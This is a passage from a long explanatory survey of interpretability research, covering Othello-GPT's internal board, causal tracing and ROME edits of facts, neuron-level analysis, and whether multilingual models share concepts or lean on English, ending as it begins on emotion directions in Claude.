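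The discovery let Nanda and colleagues replace the repeated adjustments with ordinary steering. At each layer, they added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for the chosen square. In the example, white is to move and the black disc on D4 is "yours", so the researcher adds the "mine" direction for D4. This simpler edit worked as well as the original method. They also found a direction for discs that had changed colour on the latest move, and subtracting it often made the model predict moves as if the disc had not changed.

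| Edit | Average errors without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| The same, after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract the "changed colour" direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

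### A board built from many small rules

A person would work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot do this, because it would need one layer per move, up to 60, and it has eight.

Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's individual neurons in 2024 concluded that the model relies on a large collection of local rules. One neuron responds when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the model's internal board towards opposing discs on B4, C4 and D4. The rule does not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board, and when it is wrong, later layers have to correct it. The model also chooses moves using many narrow rules. The same researchers found 610 neurons that each detected, almost perfectly, patterns that make one particular move legal.

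This is good evidence that the model does not represent the rule of Othello as a single idea. It seems to use separate detectors for separate places, whereas a person can state the rule in a sentence and apply it anywhere on the board. The evidence does not count against the model having an internal board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which uses decision trees to find such neurons, still describes a two-step procedure in which the model updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. The board may also be more unified than the rules that produce it, since *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds common structure in the directions for different squares.

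Late in the game, the model probably uses simpler cues as well as its internal board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Simpler cues may work at this stage because few empty squares are left. Editing the board still changed the model's predictions, as the table shows.

Even so, the local rules work well together. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game but reaches only about 7% near the end. Probes could also identify from the activations which rule an illegal move had broken, though they left it to later work to test whether the model uses this information.

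### Taxi routes and detours

Predicting legal moves is a weaker test of a world model than it looks. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an imaginary game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picked columns at random, with no record of the game, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

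They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, any continuation that is valid after only one of the sequences should be allowed only after that one.

They tried this on models trained to give directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. Yet the model had weaknesses that the probe's accuracy didn't reveal. It scored only 10% on the same-state test, and its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%.

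The Othello-GPT model trained on random games did much better. It scored 98% on the same-state test, and nearly all its games stayed legal even when the researchers replaced half its moves. Li and colleagues had also trained a version on championship games, which scored 0%. When the researchers replaced just 1% of its moves, a third of its games contained an illegal move.

The board found in Othello-GPT passes these tests, but only when the model is trained on the larger, more varied set of games. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so a model trained on their games may be able to rely on patterns of expert play. That model also trained on far fewer games, about 112,000 compared with 20 million, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

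### Using the board for something else

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether models trained on Othello use the board state when they learn a new task. They assigned arbitrary labels, 0 or 1, to Othello boards and trained each model further on 100 labelled examples. They then checked whether it gave the same label to different games that reached the same board. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect), a model with the same basic design as Othello-GPT scored 0.70, while an untrained one scored 0.71.

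When the researchers trained a model to output the board itself, it often produced boards that contained mistakes but allowed exactly the right legal moves. They concluded that such models often recover "enough of" the board to find the next legal moves.

This is the most serious evidence against calling the board abstract, because it bears on one of the five tests, reuse by different operations. The edits show that the board affects every legal move the model predicts, but the model was trained only to predict legal moves. The two findings are compatible, because further training changes the weights, and with only 100 examples a model may learn to use whatever is easiest, such as the list of legal moves it has already computed.

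The same study found a more striking failure in physics. A model trained on simulated solar systems predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it to predict the force of gravity on each planet and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. The formulas they found made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It never learned this very well. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, with some noise added during training. What the model then learned depended on how much of the past it could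 see:

- With the last 100 positions available, a probe could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's description of orbits.
- With only the last two, a probe could read the force almost perfectly, as in Newton's.

Liu and colleagues regard the first of these as curve-fitting. But an ellipse is also an abstraction from a list of positions, so a model without Newton's laws may still have learned more than surface patterns. Their evidence comes from probes in a simplified version of the task, and the model may not use the information the probes detect.

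A model can also represent the board but fail to use it when choosing a move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for sequences of moves that would make game-playing models predict illegal moves. Even when the model chose an illegal move, the board that a probe read from its activations tended to be closer to the truth than the move was. Training the model to report the board alongside its moves barely reduced its errors. These results suggest a weaker link between board and move than the Othello edits do, at least on sequences chosen to cause mistakes.

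### Chess and larger models

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended the Othello result to chess, using human games. His own account, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes a 50-million-weight model trained on 5 million games to predict the next character of the written record. It reached a rating of about 1300, roughly that of a casual club player, and linear probes could read the board from its activations. It had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps to predict their next moves. Since this model learned from human games, the failure of the championship Othello model cannot mean that a model needs random games to learn a board. It would still be useful to test how Karvonen's model copes with detours.

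Edits also work in chess, though less reliably. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) changed a chess model's internal board and judged success by the probability the model then gave to legal moves. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, while edits based on sparse features succeeded only 41% of the time.

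More abstract chess concepts are harder to isolate than the state of a board, because they overlap with many others and there is no exact state to check an edit against. One such concept is the pin, where moving a piece would expose its own king to attack. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* found a direction for pins in a much larger chess model, and changing the activations along it altered the model's evaluation of the position. But controls, including a placebo direction for a broader concept, made it doubtful that the model was responding to the pin as such.

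Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess program Leela represents good moves several turns ahead, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. But Leela receives the board as input, so this finding is evidence about planning rather than about inferring a hidden state.

### From Othello to ordinary text

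Othello-GPT refutes the general claim that a system trained only to predict sequences cannot learn to represent the state underlying them. It learned to represent the colours of the discs, which appear in neither its input nor its output, and it uses them to choose moves, even on boards that no game could produce. Bender and Koller could still argue that the model does not know what a disc is.

The result's implications for models trained on text are much less clear. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, learned the Othello board with up to 99% accuracy and represented it in similar ways, so the finding does not depend on one small network. But the researchers trained these models on Othello too, so the results do not show what the models had learned from ordinary text.

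Text also differs from random games in that people write for a purpose. This could matter because the fragile models were trained on purposeful moves, those of championship players and taxi drivers. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models short puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues but scored only 21% on the same-state test, often accepting a further clue after one set of statements and rejecting it after an equivalent set. These models are now old, and the researchers tested only their answers. But text also covers an enormous range of tasks, and one reusable representation of a city is more useful to a model that must answer many kinds of question about it than to a model that only predicts the next turn.

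In practice, it is hard to know which concepts to look for in a model. In Othello, researchers could list all 64 squares and check every edit against the rules, but they still began by looking for black and white when the model used "mine" and "yours". Researchers have no such list of concepts for a language model, so when an edit fails, they may have targeted the wrong concept. They also have no game rules to determine what the edited model should answer, so they need another standard to judge whether an edit worked.

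## Recalling a fact: how a concept forms layer by layer

Researchers can judge an edit against simple facts, much as they can against the rules of Othello. If they change a model's activations so that it treats the Israeli city of Tiberias as Moroccan, the model should also place the city in Africa instead of Asia. Models recall facts in stages, so researchers can intervene at different layers to find out roughly when a model identifies a thing, retrieves information about it and uses that information.

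### From a name to an answer

Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model predicts "basketball". The token "Jordan" could refer to a country, a river or many different people, so the model also needs the first name. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, describes the steps. At "Jordan", the model combines the information that the current token is "Jordan" with the information that the previous one is "Michael". MLPs use this combination as a key to look up facts about the person, including basketball and Chicago, and add them to the residual stream. Attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

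The model does the lookup before the sentence specifies which fact is needed. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the activations at "Jordan" are the same whether the rest of the sentence is about his sport or his birthplace. The same early lookup would explain why "France" and "Paris" already ranked high at "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower demonstration.

The review also gives a reason to expect a single direction for basketball at each layer. Many later computations could use the concept, for example to predict that a news article about Jordan will mention a stadium, and the model also uses it for other players. With a shared format, the model doesn't have to learn a separate one for each computation. But if only one later computation uses a concept, the model may not store it in the shared format.

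Recalling a single fact, however, is weak evidence of abstraction. The model outputs "basketball", so the concept fails the test of appearing in neither the input nor the output, and a table of names and sports would give the same answer. Answers to questions that chain two facts are harder to explain with a table, because the model has to work out a step that appears nowhere in the text.

### Causal tracing

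Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for these stages in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, is an early form of activation patching. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers save all its activations.
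2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation.

Two differences in the probability of the correct answer summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trace, in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.401, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.4.

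Across 1,000 factual statements, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. They had expected a strong effect at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, but the effect at the subject's name was a new finding. Most of this effect came from MLPs. Restoring their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

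To separate the name from the facts about it, the researchers restored an activation as before, but held the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. This fits the Michael Jordan example. Activations at low layers hold little more than the name, so the MLPs above still have to retrieve the facts, whereas activations at higher layers already contain them.

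### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues then tested their account by changing the model's weights. They treated one matrix in a middle MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k stands for the Space Needle, and the value v is what the layer adds to the residual stream. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), searches for a v that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes W so that

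Wk = v,

while disturbing other memories as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

A later study by Hase and colleagues undermined this inference. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already recalled correctly, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME worked there. If facts are easiest to edit where the model stores them, the two should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

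Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, some as early as layers 1–3 and others at layers 16–20. Yet at every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved over 96% of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability. Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the true answer despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing helped predict success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

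This may be because layers add to a shared residual stream, so an edited layer can add enough "Paris" to outweigh the "Seattle" that other layers supply. ROME searches for a value that has this effect. A successful edit therefore shows that later layers respond to what the researcher inserted, but the original fact may be stored elsewhere. The same caution applies to steering and swaps.

Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to locate information during a run. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP could store a given fact equally well. That would explain why edits succeed at so many middle layers, but not why they succeed outside the middle.

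### Facts across many neurons

A layer is a very coarse location, since one MLP contains thousands of neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe what each of them does. A neuron has a fixed vector w, and it adds its activation a times that vector to the residual stream. The whole MLP therefore adds

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each term has the same form as steering, except that the model sets the strength itself.

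Many researchers stopped studying individual neurons because the same neuron often responds to unrelated texts. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic fellowship programme, November 2026), examined what neurons add as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

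The example also shows that a neuron can be easy to interpret without being abstract. The two Johns share only a name, so this neuron seems to supply a word rather than an idea of a person.

Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see which ones a fact depended on. They usually had to switch off many before the model got the fact wrong, and these neurons generally represented related concepts. Recalling a fact is therefore only roughly like looking it up in a database, which keeps each entry in one place. The model seems to reach an answer through several associations that support one another. A sceptic could fairly say that a pattern matcher would also have such associations. The result is better evidence that researchers can read the parts of a fact than that the model understands it.

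A model that gives a wrong answer may also still contain the fact. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Other recent work supports the return to analyzing neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and changed a model's answers by steering those neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concluded that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

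But a large model may use too many neurons for anyone to follow. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. These figures are for predicting text in general, and recalling one fact may take far fewer.

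### A mixture of two countries

Neurons and weights show how a model retrieves facts about a thing it has identified. Researchers at Anthropic tested the earlier step, identification, by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 an input that no text could contain. The experiment, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, blends the embeddings of two country names, the vectors that represent them before the first layer. If e₁ is the embedding for "France" and e₂ the one for "Japan", a blend has the form

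(1 − m)e₁ + m e₂,

where m is the share of Japan. At m = 0.3, the input is 70% France and 30% Japan.

The researchers used sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences. In the early layers, slightly increasing one country's share of the input mixture slightly increased its share of the activation. From about 38% of the way through the model, the activation settled on one country or the other.

The blend does not survive, so the layers do more than pass the input along. The model appears to process the mixed vector as an unclear case of something familiar and resolve it to one country. The J-lens gives a similar picture. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the words it finds are mostly noise, and coherent concepts appear only after that.

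When the model settles on France, it may have identified only the word and not the country. A model that handled only word forms would also need to identify the word. To show that the model represents the country, researchers need to change the activation and see whether the model's answers about related facts change too.

### Moving a city to another country

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) made this kind of change in four models. They studied chains of categories in five domains. One chain goes from Tokyo to Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia, and another from Lionel Messi to soccer player to athlete. For each domain and level, they estimated a linear map from the activation for a thing to the activation for the category just above it. They then ran the maps backwards to get directions such as "part of France".

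To move Paris to Germany, they changed the activation h at the last token of "Paris" to

h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France),

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and β sets the strength of the change. They counted an edit as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, 56% of edits succeeded, a causal score of 0.56. Random changes of the same size scored 0.0014, so the direction clearly mattered.

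The maps also worked on new cases within the same domain. For places, the researchers estimated them from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested them on Asia and Africa. But a map estimated in one domain was much less effective in another, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. The model seems to use separate sets of directions for places, people and organisms rather than one general idea of belonging to a larger category, although the sets have similar internal shapes.

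In some edits, the researchers changed only the country and then asked the model about the region and continent. For Tiberias, they replaced Israel with Morocco, and the model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the region and continent should have stayed the same, and they did in 85% of cases.

The averages suggest a less tidy process than this result, which looks like a model drawing conclusions from a changed belief. When the edit should have changed all three levels, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. So in at least 33% of cases, the model moved the place to a new continent while still preferring the old country, which means it cannot have worked out the new continent from the country. The direction for Morocco probably also contains some information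 about Africa, which may be enough to change the continent directly. Sakata and colleagues likewise say that their results do not establish a step-by-step chain of effects.

The score of 0.56 also overstates how well the edits worked, because the new category only had to rank above the old one. The new category became the model's top answer in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit. In the tests that extended to higher categories, the original answer stayed in first place in most failures. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B was even harder to change. For organisms, the directions identified the correct category 80% of the time, but edits along them succeeded only 12% of the time.

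### What the timing of an edit reveals

Sakata and colleagues repeated the Llama edits in different ranges of layers, always at the last token of the name.

| Layers changed | Causal score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.56 |
| 1–10 | 0.40 |
| 12–21 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 0.002 |

Each of the restricted edits covered ten layers, so the number of layers cannot explain why the early edits worked so much better. A more likely reason, which Sakata and colleagues suggest, is that by the middle layers attention has already copied "France" from "Paris" to the end of the sentence, so a change at "Paris" comes too late to affect the copy.

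The later layers might instead represent the country along a different direction, in which case the researchers were making the wrong change. Shone and Dunlap provide some evidence against this. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

The success or failure of an edit doesn't show when a concept forms, so the table doesn't establish that Llama identifies the country in layers 1–10. Information added at layer 3 can remain until attention uses it at layer 11, so the early edits may have supplied the country before the model had computed it. A successful edit shows that some later part of the model can still use the information, while a failed edit suggests that the parts that use it may already have read it.

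The other experiments come closer to locating that moment. Somewhere in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, the restored activations stopped depending on further MLP computation, which suggests that the model had finished retrieving the facts. In Claude, the blended countries separated at about 38% of the model's depth, and layer 12 of Llama's 32 is at about the same relative depth. The match may well be a coincidence, since the Claude experiment detects when the model settles on a country and the Llama experiment detects when it is too late to change it.

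An edit can fail because it is made too late. Researchers who edited "Paris" only at layer 20 could wrongly conclude that the direction for France has no influence on the model. At that layer, they would probably need to edit the end of the sentence instead, where the model is about to name the country.

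## One concept shared by several languages

A direction that makes a model place Paris in Germany instead of France might represent the English word "France" rather than the country. Researchers can check this with translation, which changes the words but keeps the concept. English paraphrases usually share some words, which a model could use to match them. "Small", "petit" and 小 have no letters in common, so a model that represents them alike must be using something other than their written form.

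A model could translate well without using a concept shared between languages, if it had learned a separate list of word pairs for every pair of languages. Researchers therefore have to find out whether it uses a common concept when it translates.

### Changing the language and the concept separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) looked for a concept shared across languages, using activation patching on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt gave five words with their translations, then a sixth word for the model to translate. In their main example, the model had to translate German "Buch" (book) into Italian in one prompt and French "citron" (lemon) into Chinese in the other. They copied the activation at the last token of the Italian prompt into the same place in the Chinese prompt, one layer at a time. They did this for 200 pairs of prompts.

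| Layer copied | Answer to the Chinese prompt | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬, Chinese for lemon | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone", Italian for lemon | The language |
| 17–31 | "libro", Italian for book | The language and the concept |

"Limone" is not the right answer to either prompt. By layer 12, the activation at the last token of the Italian prompt apparently encoded the instruction to answer in Italian, but not yet the concept of a book. Copying that activation therefore changed only the language, and the model still took the concept of a lemon from the Chinese prompt.

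Language does not always come first. Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual recall found the opposite order.

To change the concept alone, they replaced the activations at the last token of "citron" with those from "Buch", from a chosen layer through the last. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book" if the replacement began by layer 15. Replacements that began later did not change the concept, as with the countries in Llama 3.1.

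### Why an average of languages works better

Both results also fit a less abstract account, in which Llama represents "Buch" as a specifically German word and then applies a German-to-Chinese rule. With ten languages, it would need 90 such rules, one for each ordered pair. A model with shared concepts would need only ten ways to put a concept into words, one for each output language.

To decide between these accounts, Dumas and colleagues took activations for the same concept from prompts with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted their average. Suppose each activation is the sum of two parts:

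h = z_concept + z_language.

If concept and language are separable, averaging across the five source languages keeps the whole concept part and mixes only the language parts. If they are inseparable, the average mixes five different representations, and translation should get worse. Translation improved, with the correct Chinese word receiving a higher probability from the average than from a single source language.

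This is probably because each language introduces different errors. German "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, but Spanish "castillo" doesn't mean a lock. Averaging the two would halve the "lock" part and leave "castle" at full strength. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. Averaging over five sets of examples in the same pair of languages didn't produce this improvement, presumably because every set had the same errors. The researchers found the same improvement from mixing languages in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

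Chinese was one of the five input languages and also the language of the answer, so the average included an activation for the answer itself, which weakens the translation result. A further experiment avoided this problem by averaging activations only for non-English words and inserting the averages into a prompt that asked for a definition in English. The resulting definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when given the word directly, or closer. This is also some evidence of reuse, since the model wrote definitions using a concept taken from translation prompts.

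Dumas and colleagues tested easy concepts, taken from a list of 200 things that a picture can show. They did not test concepts closely tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. But sharing extends beyond nouns. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found sparse features for number, gender and tense that were shared by many languages in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Ablating only these features reduced classifiers' accuracy to near chance across languages.

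### The opposite of "small"

A translation prompt may encourage a model to keep concept and language apart, since that is the task, but a question about antonyms does not. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the sparse features that led to each answer. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select a word in that language.

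Of 27 features in the shared parts of the process, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

The researchers then edited each part of the process:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question.
- They replaced "small" with "hot", again using features from an English prompt. Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
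- They replaced the features that tracked the language. Claude gave the same answer in a different language.

The edit from "small" to "hot" is especially informative because the answer, like "Thursday" in the bank example, is neither of the exchanged concepts. Claude gave this answer even in French and Chinese, when the inserted features came from English. The synonym edit is weaker evidence about normal processing, since the researchers had to insert the features at six times their usual strength. They also could not see with their method how the features for opposites affect attention, which seems to be an important step.

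To see whether languages shared features more generally, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examined the same question in 2026 with a different method. The researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), and it answered 大 (big). The J-lens, which finds words that a model is disposed to say, showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", Claude answered 长 (long).

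This swap tests less than the edit from "small" to "hot", because it replaces the answer after Claude has found it, so Claude only had to express the new concept in Chinese. The J-lens also showed the word "Chinese", and Claude might use this concept to keep track of the output language. But in another experiment, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's answers about a Spanish passage but not the language in which it continued the passage.

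### Neutral concepts or English ones

A sceptic could accept these results and argue that the model translates everything into English words, then matches patterns among them. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) investigated this possibility in *Do Llamas Work in English?* Llama 2's training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They gave it prompts such as one asking for the Chinese for French "fleur" and applied the logit lens at every layer. In the 80-layer version, they found three phases:

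1. In layers 1–40, no language stood out.
2. In layers 41–70, the English word, such as "flower", was the most likely.
3. In layers 71–80, the Chinese word, 花, took over.

The researchers proposed that Llama works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because it has read so much English. They did not conclude that it translates into English first. The logit lens detects only the part of an activation that points towards output words, and by their measure this part was small throughout the English phase. The rest could hold context, the target language and other aspects of the concept.

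In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argued for a stronger claim, that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They had four models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Chinese sentences, it appeared for 71% of the words written by Gemma 2 27B, which Google trained mainly on English, and 41% of those written by Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages. The English equivalent often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama 3.1 70B it rarely appeared for words such as "the" and "of".

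Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards chosen topics. Steering vectors made from English text generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that if the models' concepts were neutral between languages, vectors from every language should work about equally well. But English vectors might also work better because models are trained on far more English, which would make these vectors less noisy estimates of a shared concept, like the averages in the translation experiment.

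Neel Nanda raises two further doubts about the evidence from Claude in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. One is that the vectors for a word and its translation probably overlap a good deal and differ mainly by a language part. The arithmetic of a swap shows why this matters. Exchanging the strengths of two directions adds a multiple of the difference between them to the activation. If each vector is a concept part plus a language part, the difference is

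(long + English) − (big + English) = long − big.

The English part cancels out. The vectors for 长 and 大 would give the same difference, so the swap could succeed whether or not Claude was using English. A successful swap would still be evidence of a shared concept, because it relies on a part the two languages have in common.

Nanda's other doubt is that common English words may have longer vectors, which would give them more extreme scores and more places near the top of the list. For example, if an activation points equally towards "big" and 大, but the vector for "big" is 20% longer, the scores might be 12 and 10. The lens would then make "big" about seven times as likely as 大 (e² ≈ 7.4). Nanda still thinks that, on balance, Claude represents things in English by default. The 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku supports a similar view without relying on the J-lens. It found shared features,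 but their direct connections to English output words were stronger than those to words in other languages.

### Models trained mainly on other languages

If the preference for English comes from the training text, models trained on different text should have different preferences. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* by applying the logit lens to three models of the same size while they generated Japanese text.

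| Model | Training text | Main language in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then further text that was 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Japanese |

LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese for answers in Chinese, and English for answers in French. So English has no special status in this model, and the internal language tends to be whichever of its two main languages is closer to the language of the answer.

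For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. They scored each sparse feature by how evenly its activity was spread across languages. In their main models, which used five languages, a feature would score 0 if it was active in only one language, 0.43 if it was equally active in two, and 1 if it was equally active in all five. In the model trained without English, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end, as it did in models whose training text was between 20% and 90% English.

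This is the best evidence against the idea that models just translate into a dominant language, because this model didn't have one. The evidence is limited, though, because a feature can be active in several languages without meaning the same thing in each, and the pattern did not appear in models with only four layers. However, when Harrasse and colleagues replaced features in the final layers, the model switched languages, which confirms that those features help determine the output language.

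Recent work still finds the preference for English in models trained on a lot of English text. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used patching and the logit lens, and found that the language signal in the middle layers is a default towards English and other common languages in Latin script. When the target language was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic characters stayed at or below 10% until layer 23, then jumped to 38% at layer 24. This seems to conflict with the early signal for Italian in Llama 2, although the models and tasks differ.

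Nanda suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, shifts towards English words at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese do. It describes evidence from the logit lens as suggestive rather than causal. Such results may partly reflect the method, a question raised in the title of *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026).

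A sharper test would use meanings that English covers with a single word. French has "savoir" for knowing a fact and "connaître" for knowing a person, and Spanish has "saber" and "conocer", but English uses "know" for both. Researchers could copy the activation for "savoir" or "connaître" into a prompt that asks for a Spanish translation, at a layer where the logit lens shows only "know". If the model then chose the right Spanish verb each time, the activation would have to contain more than the English word.

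## Strengthening broad concepts: landmarks and emotions

A concept that several languages share may not depend on words at all. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a sparse feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active on text about the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained their sparse autoencoder only on text. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Claude's responses came to focus on the bridge when the researchers strengthened the feature far beyond its normal range. When asked about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

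The pictures are good evidence that the feature did not depend on any particular wording. The steering is weaker evidence, because a direction that only made the words "bridge" and "San Francisco" more likely would also have changed the subject to the bridge. Emotions allow a better test, because an emotion can affect what people do even if they never mention it.

### Finding emotions in stories

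In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way. They banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion indirectly. In one story about desperation, a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his belongings to a pawn shop.

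The researchers then ran the stories through Claude and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting from the fiftieth token of each story. To get an emotion's direction, they subtracted the average across all 171 emotions from that emotion's average. They also removed the main patterns of variation they found in emotionally neutral dialogues.

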